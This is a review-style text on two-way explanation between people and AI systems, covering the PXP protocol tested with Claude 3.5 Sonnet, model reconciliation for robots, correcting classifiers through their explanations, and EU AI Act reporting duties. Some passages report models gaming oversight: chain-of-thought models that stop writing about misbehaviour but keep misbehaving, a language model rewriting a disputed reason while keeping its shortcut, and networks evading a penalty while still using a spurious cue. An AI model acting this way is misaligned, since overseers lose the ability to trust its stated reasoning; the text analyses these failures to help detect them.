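Language models can discuss their answers with people who don't write logical rules. *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) tested PXP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 chest X-rays and 20 drug molecules. The model had to diagnose each X-ray or propose a way to synthesise each molecule, and give its reasons.

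No radiologists were available, so a database of expert diagnoses and reports took their place. A second language model judged whether two reports were consistent. For the molecules, a chemist on the research team replied in one run, and two chemists with different levels of training each did another run. Sessions could last up to ten messages.

Mestha and colleagues call a session strongly intelligible for an agent if that agent sends only RATIFY and REVISE, and ultra-strongly intelligible if it also sends at least one REVISE. The table shows how many of the 20 sessions qualified. The radiology figures are medians of five runs.

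| | Radiology database | Team's chemist | Less expert chemist | More expert chemist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way for the human side | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| One-way for the machine | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Two-way | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Strong for the human side | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Strong for the machine | 19 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Ultra-strong for the human side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strong for the machine | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

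The two-way figures are high partly because of how the researchers assigned the tags. In the original protocol, an agent sends REVISE only when it has changed its mind and now agrees with the other's answer and reason. In this software, any change counted as REVISE, even from one wrong diagnosis to another. The software also didn't allow REJECT at the start of a session, so early on even complete disagreement was tagged REFUTE or REVISE. Both choices make it easier for a session to count as intelligible.

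Some sessions also involved real exchange. The team's chemist and the model agreed within three messages in 8 sessions, and after refutations and revisions in another 7. The less expert chemist had more intelligible sessions than the more expert one, but Mestha and colleagues attribute this to chance, because the model can propose very different syntheses for the same molecule.

The zeros for the human side are the most interesting result, but they are easy to overinterpret. The zero for radiology was inevitable because the database's responses could not change. The chemists could change their minds, but a chemist who refuted a proposal and was later persuaded by it would not count, because a single REFUTE rules out strong intelligibility. In all the strongly intelligible sessions on the human side, both parties ratified immediately. The test therefore provides no evidence that the chemists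 learned anything from the model, and it would have missed some ways they could have learned from it.

### Two parties can ratify the same error

None of these tags shows that an answer is correct. At hospital A, a radiologist might mistake an old scar for pneumonia while the classifier flags the same image because of the scanner's marker. If a separate program writes plausible reports for the classifier, it may give the reason as "opacity in the lower lobe". The radiologist and the classifier would then match on both diagnosis and reason, and both would ratify, even though the diagnosis is wrong and the reason given is not the one the classifier used.

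Agreement between the radiologist and the classifier is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about 10% of images and can only answer "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". If their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so when they agree they are right almost 99% of the time. But developers often train classifiers on radiologists' diagnoses, which could teach the classifier to make the radiologists' mistakes. If both are wrong on 8% of images, they are both right on 88%, so when they agree they are right about 92% of the time, hardly better than the 90% that either achieves alone.

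PXP can bring in the truth through an oracle, a source whose answers are always right. In medicine this might be a biopsy, to the extent that its results can be treated as certain. Baskar and colleagues prove that if one agent has the oracle's answer for a case and the two agents reach agreement, the other agent's answer will match the oracle's. The proof assumes that if one answer matches a second, and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third. This can fail if answers count as matching when they are merely close. With a tolerance of five points, a severity score of 50 matches 54 and 54 matches 58, but 50 doesn't match 58. The guarantee also covers only the answer, so both agents could still share a mistaken reason for it.

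### Correcting someone's picture of a robot

Researchers in planning, where a program chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, have a more precise account of what an explanation should change. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that a plan puzzles people when their picture of the robot differs from the robot's own model.

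Let M_R be the robot's model, meaning the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. Let M_H be the person's version of it. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan needs explaining when

C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R) but C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H)

so that the plan is the best available in the robot's model but not in the person's. An explanation is a set of changes that turns M_H into a new model M′. It is complete if

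C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

and Chakraborti and colleagues look for the smallest set of changes that achieves this.

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to carry a block to another place. It topples over unless it tucks in its arm and crouches before it moves. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The person doesn't know about the toppling and expects three actions: pick up, move, put down. If every action counts equally, the extra tuck makes the robot's plan look wasteful to the person.

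The robot's model differs from the person's in three ways: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a crouch, and tucking the arm makes the robot crouch automatically. Telling the person that moving requires a tucked arm is enough, because the shortest plan that does the job then has four actions in her model too.

Later facts can undermine this short explanation. If she learns that moving requires a crouch, but not that tucking produces one, the robot's plan will seem to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further fact about the robot's model can undermine it. A monotonic explanation here would also have to include the link between tucking and crouching, so a robot that will work with someone for months may need to explain more than today's plan requires.

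The method requires the robot to know what the person believes, and Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it does. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that help people with disabilities, because people don't want to spell out everything they believe before asking for help. It instead uses a language model to guess, from the person's question, where their beliefs differ from the robot's. The method also needs a model that someone can write down as a list of facts. Planning programs have one, but the X-ray classifier's weights contain nothing like "moving requires a tucked arm".

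More importantly for a two-way check, every permitted change brings the person's model closer to the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that she might instead negotiate to change the robot's model, but their method doesn't cover this. If the robot's map is wrong, its explanation of the plan will give her the same error.

The group's user study didn't test for this danger. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical paper with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues asked 27 people to supervise a simulated search-and-rescue robot whose map might differ from theirs. After an explanation, most correctly judged whether the robot's plan was the best one or merely workable, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The researchers threatened a heavy penalty for approving an impossible plan but never showed anyone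 such a plan, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations would help people catch a mistaken robot or persuade them to trust it.

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, drop the assumption that either side is fully informed. Each has its own plan and a prediction of what the other will do. Their aim is to find explanations in both directions that minimise

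d(π_H(R), π_R) + d(π_R(H), π_H)

where π_R is what the robot will do, π_H(R) is what the person expects it to do, π_R(H) and π_H are the same with the roles reversed, and d measures how far apart two plans are. Either side can start the exchange. If the person does something unexpected while preparing a dinner party, the robot asks why, and a language model works out from her answer which of them lacks a fact. The robot then updates its own model or tells her the fact, and she repeats back what it has told her.

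A low score means the two can predict each other, which they could do while sharing a false belief about the oven. Moorman and colleagues plan to measure accuracy separately, in an experiment they have proposed but not reported. Each side will start with beliefs that are true but incomplete, so the two can settle every difference by adding facts, and neither will have to show that the other is wrong.

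### Explanation as a conversation

Model reconciliation treats explaining as filling a gap, and assumes that somebody can identify the gap in advance. Linguists and psychologists who study conversation doubt that people usually explain things this way. In their account, the two people work out what needs explaining as they talk. The explainer watches for signs of confusion and adjusts, while the listener's questions change as she learns more. If a program advises someone to retrain as a nurse, she might first ask why, then lose interest in the reasons and want to know how to apply.

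Explaining something well seems to depend heavily on watching the listener. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych found that pairs who couldn't monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors in a joint task as pairs who could. A heat map is an explanation given without any monitoring, because it looks the same whether or not the radiologist has understood it.

In interviews, doctors, other healthcare workers and policymakers said they would strongly prefer conversations to fixed explanations such as lists of important features. They wanted to treat a model as a colleague and ask it to account for its decisions. Systems such as TalkToModel partly offer this. People type questions about a model in ordinary language, and the system answers with results computed from the model.

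A long conversation can still be one-way, because the user of such a system may learn a lot about the model without changing it. Baskar and colleagues found the same gap in a model of explanatory dialogue that other researchers had built from transcripts of real conversations. In that dialogue model, the explainer can answer, clarify and argue but never concede, because it has no equivalent of PXP's REVISE for the explainer. PXP can reproduce nearly all the conversations that the dialogue model allows, and it also records concessions. But it gives the user no way to ask "what do you mean by that?", which a radiologist may need to ask before she knows whether she disagrees.

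### What the exchange requires

These accounts start from different problems, but they depend on much the same conditions.

The two sides need a **shared vocabulary**. PXP guarantees that a session will end, provided both agents make the same judgments about whether two answers match and two reasons agree. If the radiologist writes "consolidation" where the machine has "opacification", a strict comparison could treat a difference in wording as a disagreement, while a lenient one could miss a real disagreement. A machine's design also affects what information it can use. In drug-design experiments that Baskar and colleagues review, describing molecules in chemists' terms improved one kind of neural network on 71 of 73 datasets and another on only 63.

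The exchange also needs **faithful reasons**. In the formal definition, EXPLAIN derives a reason from the agent's hypothesis, but a language model's written reasons can be incomplete or false. If an expert disputes such a reason, the machine can rewrite it to satisfy her, send REVISE, and keep using the marker.

Each side needs a right to dispute what the other claims. The radiologist who reviewed the Covid system could write down her objections, but the system had no way to receive them. Baskar and colleagues describe a tool for detecting cyber-attacks that always treats the human expert's answer as correct. A machine that does this will also learn the expert's mistakes. The machine should also be able to object, at least by pointing out when a correction contradicts an earlier one.

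A **lasting record** is the easiest of these conditions to meet. In the software that Mestha and colleagues built, the two agents write their messages to a shared database and read each other's there. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of such protocols, observes that the database itself is the communication channel. It stores every objection with its session, sender and place in the sequence. If it also stored the model's version, the hospital would have a definite record to send to the vendor.

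Finally, people need **a change they can verify**. A REVISE tag shows that the machine changed its answer or reason for one case, but not that it will do better on the next. In the radiology sessions, the language model could revise an answer only if its accuracy on a separate set of cases improved. The runs with the two visiting chemists had no such requirement, and the machine sometimes counted a reply as intelligible without performing better afterwards.

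Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can accept a machine's claim without trusting its explanation. The person chooses small checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the machine replies. For example, someone reviewing a conference timetable might pick requirements at random and check them against the records of speakers and rooms. Answers that only clarify the claim don't count as evidence. The person accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it at the first failure. Language models played both the person and the machine in the simulations, so the results don't show how well people would do at this.

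A hospital could use the same approach to check that a retrained classifier ignores the scanner's marker, by pasting the marker onto randomly chosen images. If the marker still affects at least a tenth of images, 29 checks have about a 95% chance of exposing the problem, but if it affects only one image in a thousand, they will miss it about 97% of the time. More checks would help, but Zhang and colleagues point out that each one also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the hospital's staff wrongly record a failure in 1% of checks, 29 checks would reject a perfectly repaired classifier about a quarter of the time.

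## Can people correct a system by correcting its explanations?

The radiologist who faulted the Covid classifier's reasons had no way to change them. Several methods let a person mark a reason as wrong and change the model as a result, which makes the exchange between person and system two-way. Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, reviewed research on active interaction with AI and found only a handful of studies in which people could modify how a system works. Recent work mostly concerned low-risk areas such as education and leisure, and neglected healthcare and security.

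### Editing a readable model

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) describe an approach in which the system explains each prediction and the user corrects the system by editing the explanation. They say explanations should be truthful and complete but not overwhelming. Users should be able to undo a correction and see what it changed, and the system should always honour their feedback, because people stop giving feedback that seems to have no effect.

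Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It uses naive Bayes, a simple classifier that multiplies together the probabilities of a message's words in each folder. It estimates each probability as

Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

F is the number of times the word occurs in messages already in the folder. p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, usually 1, so that a word missing from the folder doesn't get a probability of zero. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses. EluciDebug shows the probabilities as bars, and dragging a word's bar upwards raises its p. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 40 times in the hockey folder, and "ice" accounts for 3 of these. Its probability is (1 + 3)/(10 + 40), or 8%. If the user drags the bar for "ice" until its p is 11, the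 probability rises to (11 + 3)/(20 + 40), or 23%.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to improve a classifier trained on only ten messages. Forty saw explanations and could add, remove or adjust words as well as label messages. The other 37 could only label messages. The table reports F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

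| Average per person | Could edit explanations | Could only label messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the short list of words used in the task | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score for understanding the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

When the classifier could use every word, plain labelling gave better results but took almost four times as many labels. After equal numbers of actions, the people who could only label never had the better classifier. Correcting reasons therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce, as with a rare disease. The study can't separate the benefit of seeing explanations from the benefit of editing them, because the second group could do neither. It was also an easy case, because most people know which words relate to hockey and the bars showed numbers that the classifier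 actually used.

Clinicians could similarly edit a generalised additive model, because each feature has its own curve. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) recounts a well-known case in which a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of returning to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the data had received better care. A clinician who saw the asthma term could raise it by hand. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents a tool for such edits that gives continuous feedback on their effects and lets users reverse them. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes the tool as a way for domain experts and data scientists to align a model with their knowledge and values.

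The clinician knows that the asthma term wrongly lowers the predicted risk, but she can't learn from the data how far to raise it if nearly all the asthma patients received the extra care. Other terms may also contain part of the error. If the model includes a term for inhaler prescriptions, that term could wrongly lower the predicted risk too, and retraining the model with the asthma term held at its edited value could shift more of the error into it. *GAM Changer* also describes the power to edit as a potential vulnerability and calls for research on how to audit and regulate it.

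### Penalising a wrong reason

A neural network has no asthma curve to drag. Ross and colleagues instead change what training rewards. An expert marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and training then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual measure of error, which is large when the network gives a low probability ŷ to the correct class k of image n. The second term contains the correction. In it, A_nd is 1 if the expert marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 if not, and the derivative measures how much a small change in that pixel would affect the network's log probabilities. The third term discourages large weights θ. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

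For the scanner's marker, the radiologist would mark the corner of each X-ray. Suppose, to keep the sum short, that a classifier has only two inputs, the marker's brightness m and the lung's opacity o, and gives a score p for which

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + wm + vo

The middle term for one image is then λ₁w²(1 − 2p)². At a score of 0.9, it equals 10.24λ₁ when the marker's weight w is 4 and 0.64λ₁ when w is 1. The opacity's weight v doesn't appear in the term because nobody marked the lung as irrelevant. Training can therefore lower the total by shrinking w and relying more on v.

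Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. During training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test the shade was random. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same kind of network on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the network recovered essentially all the lost accuracy.

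Developers usually try several values for a setting such as λ₁ and keep the one that does best on held-back images. That would work badly here, because a network that relies on the marker would also do well on held-back images from hospital A. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is far too large, the network performs no better than chance.

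The expert may not have to mark every image. In a simpler test, either of two rules could sort a set of small coloured images, and the network always learned the same one. Ross and colleagues got it to learn the other by marking about 1,000 images, 5% of the set. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

They also propose a version for when nobody knows what to mark. The developer trains one network, penalises a second for using the inputs that most affected the first, and keeps adding networks in the same way until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses among networks that reach similar accuracy in different ways. With the digits, the second network avoided the squares, though some later ones used them again. This approach could help people notice shortcuts they don't already suspect, which they rarely do. The radiologist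 would compare a model that relies on the marker with one that relies on the lungs, instead of looking at one heat map.

### Turning a correction into examples

The penalty requires a model with gradients. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe a method called CAIPI that works with any classifier and repeats the following steps:

1. The software picks an unlabelled example from which the model could learn a lot.
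2. It shows the model's prediction with an explanation from LIME.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right answer. If the prediction is right but the explanation isn't, she marks the parts that shouldn't count.
4. The software copies the example several times, changes the marked parts, keeps the correct label, and trains the model on the copies too.

At hospital A, the marker model classified 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly. Suppose the radiologist rejects its reason in all 900 cases, and the software adds a copy of each image with the marker erased if present and pasted in if absent. The marker model gets all 900 copies wrong, so it is now correct on only 900 of 1,900 images, or 47%. The lung model is still correct on about 90%, so training should now favor it.

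This works only if the edits leave no trace. Every copy with an erased marker shows an ill patient, and every copy with a pasted marker shows a healthy patient. A network that detected the editing could combine this clue with the original markers and get 1,800 of the 1,900 images right, more than the lung model does. The developer could prevent this by replacing the corner of every image, originals included, in the same way.

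*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) compared training on altered copies with using the penalty, for pictures of clothing that had similar telltale squares. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy per image, and 85% with either three copies per image or the penalty. A program supplied the corrections in place of a human annotator and made no mistakes, so these figures show what perfect corrections could achieve.

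### Diseased leaves on a telltale gel

Schramowski and colleagues then tried the penalty on a scientific problem, detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet. They photographed discs of healthy and infected leaf on a nutrient gel, taking both ordinary colour images and hyperspectral ones, which record many more wavelengths of light. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

A network trained on the hyperspectral images was right 99% of the time, which seemed suspiciously good. Heat maps showed that it recognised infected samples by the gel around the leaf, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The gel reflected light differently around infected leaves. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, and the researchers applied this one judgement to every image by marking its background. After the network was trained with the penalty,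 its heat maps highlighted the leaf tissue, and often the spots.

They also tested the networks on images whose backgrounds they had replaced. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on healthy leaves and the accuracy on infected leaves, so guessing would score 50%.

| Hyperspectral test images | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
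| Background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would conclude that the biologist had made the network worse. The other two rows are much better evidence that her correction worked, because they show what the network does without the gel.

The correction was less successful on the colour images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting the researchers tried made the network ignore the background completely. They suggest that the disease is harder to see in three colours. An expert can stop a model from relying on a bad feature, but the model can switch to a good one only if the data contain it.

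### When the correction is wrong

A radiologist who marks everything outside the lungs as irrelevant would exclude the scanner's marker, but also the heart, whose size might help show that fluid in the lungs has another cause. Ross and colleagues penalized the use of marked pixels instead of deleting them, partly because experts' marks can be imprecise. The network can still use a marked area if doing so improves its predictions enough, but this means it may also keep using the scanner's marker. EluciDebug's undo button protects more directly against mistaken corrections, but only if the user notices that predictions have got worse.

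Schramowski and colleagues also acknowledge that experts don't always know the right reasons. They leave open how many corrections a system needs and how mistaken or malicious corrections would affect it. Early in training, explanations can be arbitrarily bad. Teso and Kersting suggest showing none until the model has learned a little, because a bad explanation can distract people from what matters.

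### What correcting does to trust

Giving feedback can also change how people see a system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people the results of a simulated face detector in three rounds of 30 images. One group corrected mistakes by deleting and drawing boxes, and believed that the detector learned from this between rounds. The other group only said whether each result was right. Neither group knew that the researchers had fixed all the results in advance. Everyone saw 18 mistakes in total.

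The people who made corrections thought the detector less accurate and trusted it less, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds. People noticed the rise, but Honeycutt and colleagues detected no effect on their trust. They suspect that fixing a mistake makes it more memorable. If so, a radiologist who has spent weeks correcting a classifier might ignore it even after it has become reliable.

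The two groups differed in both their actions and their beliefs about the detector. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these differences by adding two more groups. One drew boxes without being told that the detector would learn, and the other was told it would learn but drew no boxes. Believing that the detector learned made no significant difference. Drawing boxes made people more likely to think the detector had got worse, though its accuracy never changed. The paper's introduction also reports lower trust and perceived accuracy among those who drew boxes, but neither difference is statistically significant in the detailed results. These results seem to weaken the original 2020 finding.

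The face detector gave no explanations, so these people were correcting only its answers. Two further experiments in the 2026 study used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that mattered most. People who changed the highlighted words trusted the classifier no less than others did, and people in every group thought it improved over time, although it hadn't. The researchers think this is because choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels less like correcting obvious errors. A radiologist who marks a printed label as irrelevant may see the system's use of it as an obvious error, so it isn't clear which result would apply to her.

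### A better explanation of the same behaviour

Ross and colleagues explicitly assume that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations should change the behaviour. If the explanations are not faithful, training can improve them without changing the behaviour.

A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, so a network can avoid the penalty and still rely on the marker. Suppose the marker's brightness is 0 when it is absent and 1 when it is present. For the patient whose X-ray has both the marker and an opacity, a network's score could stay at 0.3 as the brightness rises from 0 to 0.4, climb to 0.9 by 0.6, and stay there up to 1. The curve is flat at both ends, so the gradient is zero whether the marker is present or absent. The penalty is therefore zero and a gradient map shows nothing in the corner, but erasing the marker still lowers the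 score from 0.9 to 0.3.

Training doesn't always produce such an escape, since the corrected digit network did well when the squares were random. The sugar beet result is harder to interpret because the corrected network scored 95% with the original gel but only 82% to 87% with replaced backgrounds. It may still have used the gel a little in a way the maps didn't show, or the artificial backgrounds may themselves have lowered its accuracy.

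Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated system that was learning a simple rule. Wrong explanations reduced people's trust, even when the system's answers were correct. If trust depends this much on explanations, a correction that fixes only the explanations could easily win back trust the system doesn't deserve.

Researchers have observed the same problem with chains of thought. A model penalised for writing about misbehaviour can stop writing about it but continue to misbehave. As of September 2026, OpenAI says it keeps the chain of thought hidden from automated graders during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. This prevents the graders from rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable.

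Users can still object to a language model's reasoning in ordinary words. The objection becomes part of the model's input, so it can change the next answer, but the weights stay the same and a new conversation starts without it. The operator can store the objection and add it to later prompts, or the developer can train on it. If the developer rewards correct answers to new cases rather than reasoning the user would approve of, training puts less pressure on the model to change only its stated reasoning.

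A developer could also, in principle, suppress a feature inside the model that an expert considers irrelevant, such as one that responds to a professor's opinion. The technique that Ameisen and colleagues used to test their attribution graphs could do this. It would change the computation directly, but the developer would have to identify the feature correctly and check what else it does. Suppressing the feature might also damage the model's reasoning, as suppressing a much larger set of patterns did in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment.

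### Testing the repair

To find out whether a correction worked, someone has to change only the thing the expert objected to and see whether the output changes. For the X-ray classifier, this means repeating the earlier marker check on images that were not used in the correction. These images should also be edited differently from any altered copies used in training, in case the network has learned to recognise the editing. For a language model, it means asking the same question with and without the professor's opinion and comparing the answers, regardless of what appears in the chain of thought.

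This test can't detect whether a classifier has replaced one misleading cue with another. For example, hospital A's staff might also place a metal token on each patient, in a position that happens to differ between ill and healthy patients as reliably as the marker does. A classifier that has stopped using the marker could use the token instead. The table assumes that neither the marker nor the token is related to illness at hospital B.

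| What the classifier uses after the correction | Heat map highlights the marker | Score changes when the marker is erased | Accuracy at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lung | No | No | 90% |
| The marker, in a way the map misses | No | Yes | 50% |
| The token | No | No | 50% |

The heat map looks the same in all three cases. Erasing the marker reveals the problem with the second classifier but not the third, which fails only when the hospitals' practices differ.

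A passing result also applies only to the version tested. If the developer later retrains the network on hospital A's original images without the radiologist's marks, the marker will be as useful for prediction as before.

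## How do explanations and fault reports pass between developers, operators and users?

The radiologist's correction will last through the next retraining only if the vendor hears about it and records it. That depends on two-way explanation between organisations. Several channels for this exist or are being written into law, but most carry documents about a system in general rather than explanations of what it did in a particular case.

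### What developers write down

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model. A model card gives the model's intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, its training and test data, and its performance across different groups of people and conditions. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. The people who assembled a dataset answer questions about why they collected it, what it contains, who labelled it, and what they cleaned or removed.

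For the X-ray classifier, a good datasheet would reveal that portable scanners took most of the images of very ill patients. The model card might be less helpful than it seems, because it can only expose a shortcut if somebody chooses the right breakdown of the results. Suppose the vendor had ended up with the model that uses only the marker, and reported its accuracy at hospital A separately for images with and without the marker. Both figures would be a reassuring 90%. The vendor would have to report false alarms separately too, to show that the model flagged all 50 healthy patients whose images had the marker and none of the 450 whose images didn't.

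### What European law makes developers pass on

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns some of this practice into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring and many medical devices. It calls the developer the "provider". Article 13 requires developers to design these systems so that operators can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover

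- the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks;
- its performance for particular groups of people and the input data it needs, where appropriate;
- how people should oversee it, maintain it and collect its logs.

The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. If the classifier produces heat maps, the vendor must describe them. This clause doesn't require a vendor to build such a feature, although the general duty to make output interpretable may require a similar one. Article 13 also doesn't set a test for whether an explanation is faithful.

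The contractor in the X-ray example doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. If it sells the classifier under its own name or substantially modifies it, Article 25 makes the contractor the provider, with all the provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies what the original developer then owes the new provider, including adequate technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. It also adds fines for developers that don't comply. But a contractor that merely connects the classifier to the hospital's archive may not count as a provider, and the instructions required by Article 13 are addressed to operators, so the contractor could easily reverse black and white in the images without having seen the vendor's requirements for input data.

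Article 53 covers general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build into their own products. Developers must give those companies enough documentation to understand what a model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. This must include the type and origin of the training data, where applicable. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content. They can protect trade secrets, and the documentation duties don't apply to most free, open-source models. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The rules give the X-ray vendor some of the information it lacks about a purchased base model, but a summary of sources won't let it trace a behaviour back to particular examples.

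### When the high-risk duties begin

In July 2026 the EU postponed Articles 13 and 26 (on operators), partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, including those for employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review), such as a bank's loan model. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices such as the X-ray classifier. The Commission can also relax Article 13 for some of these products if their own laws offer equivalent protection.

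A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling new copies if it sold at least one before that date. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage repairs, because a vendor might lose it by redesigning its classifier in response to a hospital's complaint. How much it discourages them will depend on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant design change.

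### What operators have to send back

Under Article 26, the hospital must monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions, pass relevant information to the vendor, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents to the vendor immediately.

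Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data about the system's performance, including data from operators, for as long as the system is in use. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission will publish guidance by 2 September 2027 with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, instead of imposing a common template as previously required.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must then investigate and take corrective action, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law already covers harm to patients.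 For high-risk systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, the European Union has directed most reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

The postponement doesn't mention Articles 72 and 73, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the two articles probably don't apply to any system yet.

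Even once all these duties apply, the scanner's marker could go unreported:

- A radiologist notices odd flags, but the Act doesn't lay down how her objection should reach whoever writes to the vendor.
- The hospital monitors the system according to the vendor's instructions, so it mostly looks for problems the vendor foresaw.
- Each patient the marker model misses looks like an ordinary diagnostic error, and radiologists overrule its false alarms, so there may never be an identifiable serious incident.
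- The vendor receives performance data from several hospitals but doesn't know which scanner took each image.

A developer's reply to a fault report can also fail to reach the operator. Article 20 requires a developer to correct a system that breaks the Act's requirements and to inform its operators, but a hospital that reports a lesser weakness has no clear right to an answer.

### What an affected person can ask

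Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an operator bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused loan applicant could use this right once the rules for credit scoring take effect. The pneumonia patient generally couldn't, because Article 86 covers systems the Act lists by use, not those that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

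The loan applicant may already have a similar right under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The EU Court of Justice clarified that right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked the EU court what that phrase meant.

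The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The customer can't run the model, so someone with access to it would have to check this counterfactual explanation.

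If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't put trade secrets first as a general rule. The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a loan officer who makes up her own mind may take the case outside it. However, the Court ruled in an earlier case that producing a credit score can itself count as a solely automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

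| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Does it require an explanation of a particular result? | When it matters in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Developer gives operator instructions for use | No, but operators must be able to interpret outputs | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model gives integrators documentation | No | Since August 2025 |
| Article 26 | Operator tells developer about problems and incidents | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
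| Article 72 | Developer collects and analyses performance data | No | Probably as for Article 26 |
| Article 73 | Developer reports serious incidents to authorities and investigates them | Only as far as the investigation needs one | Probably as for Article 26 |
| Article 86 | Operator explains a decision to the affected person | Yes | Probably December 2027 |
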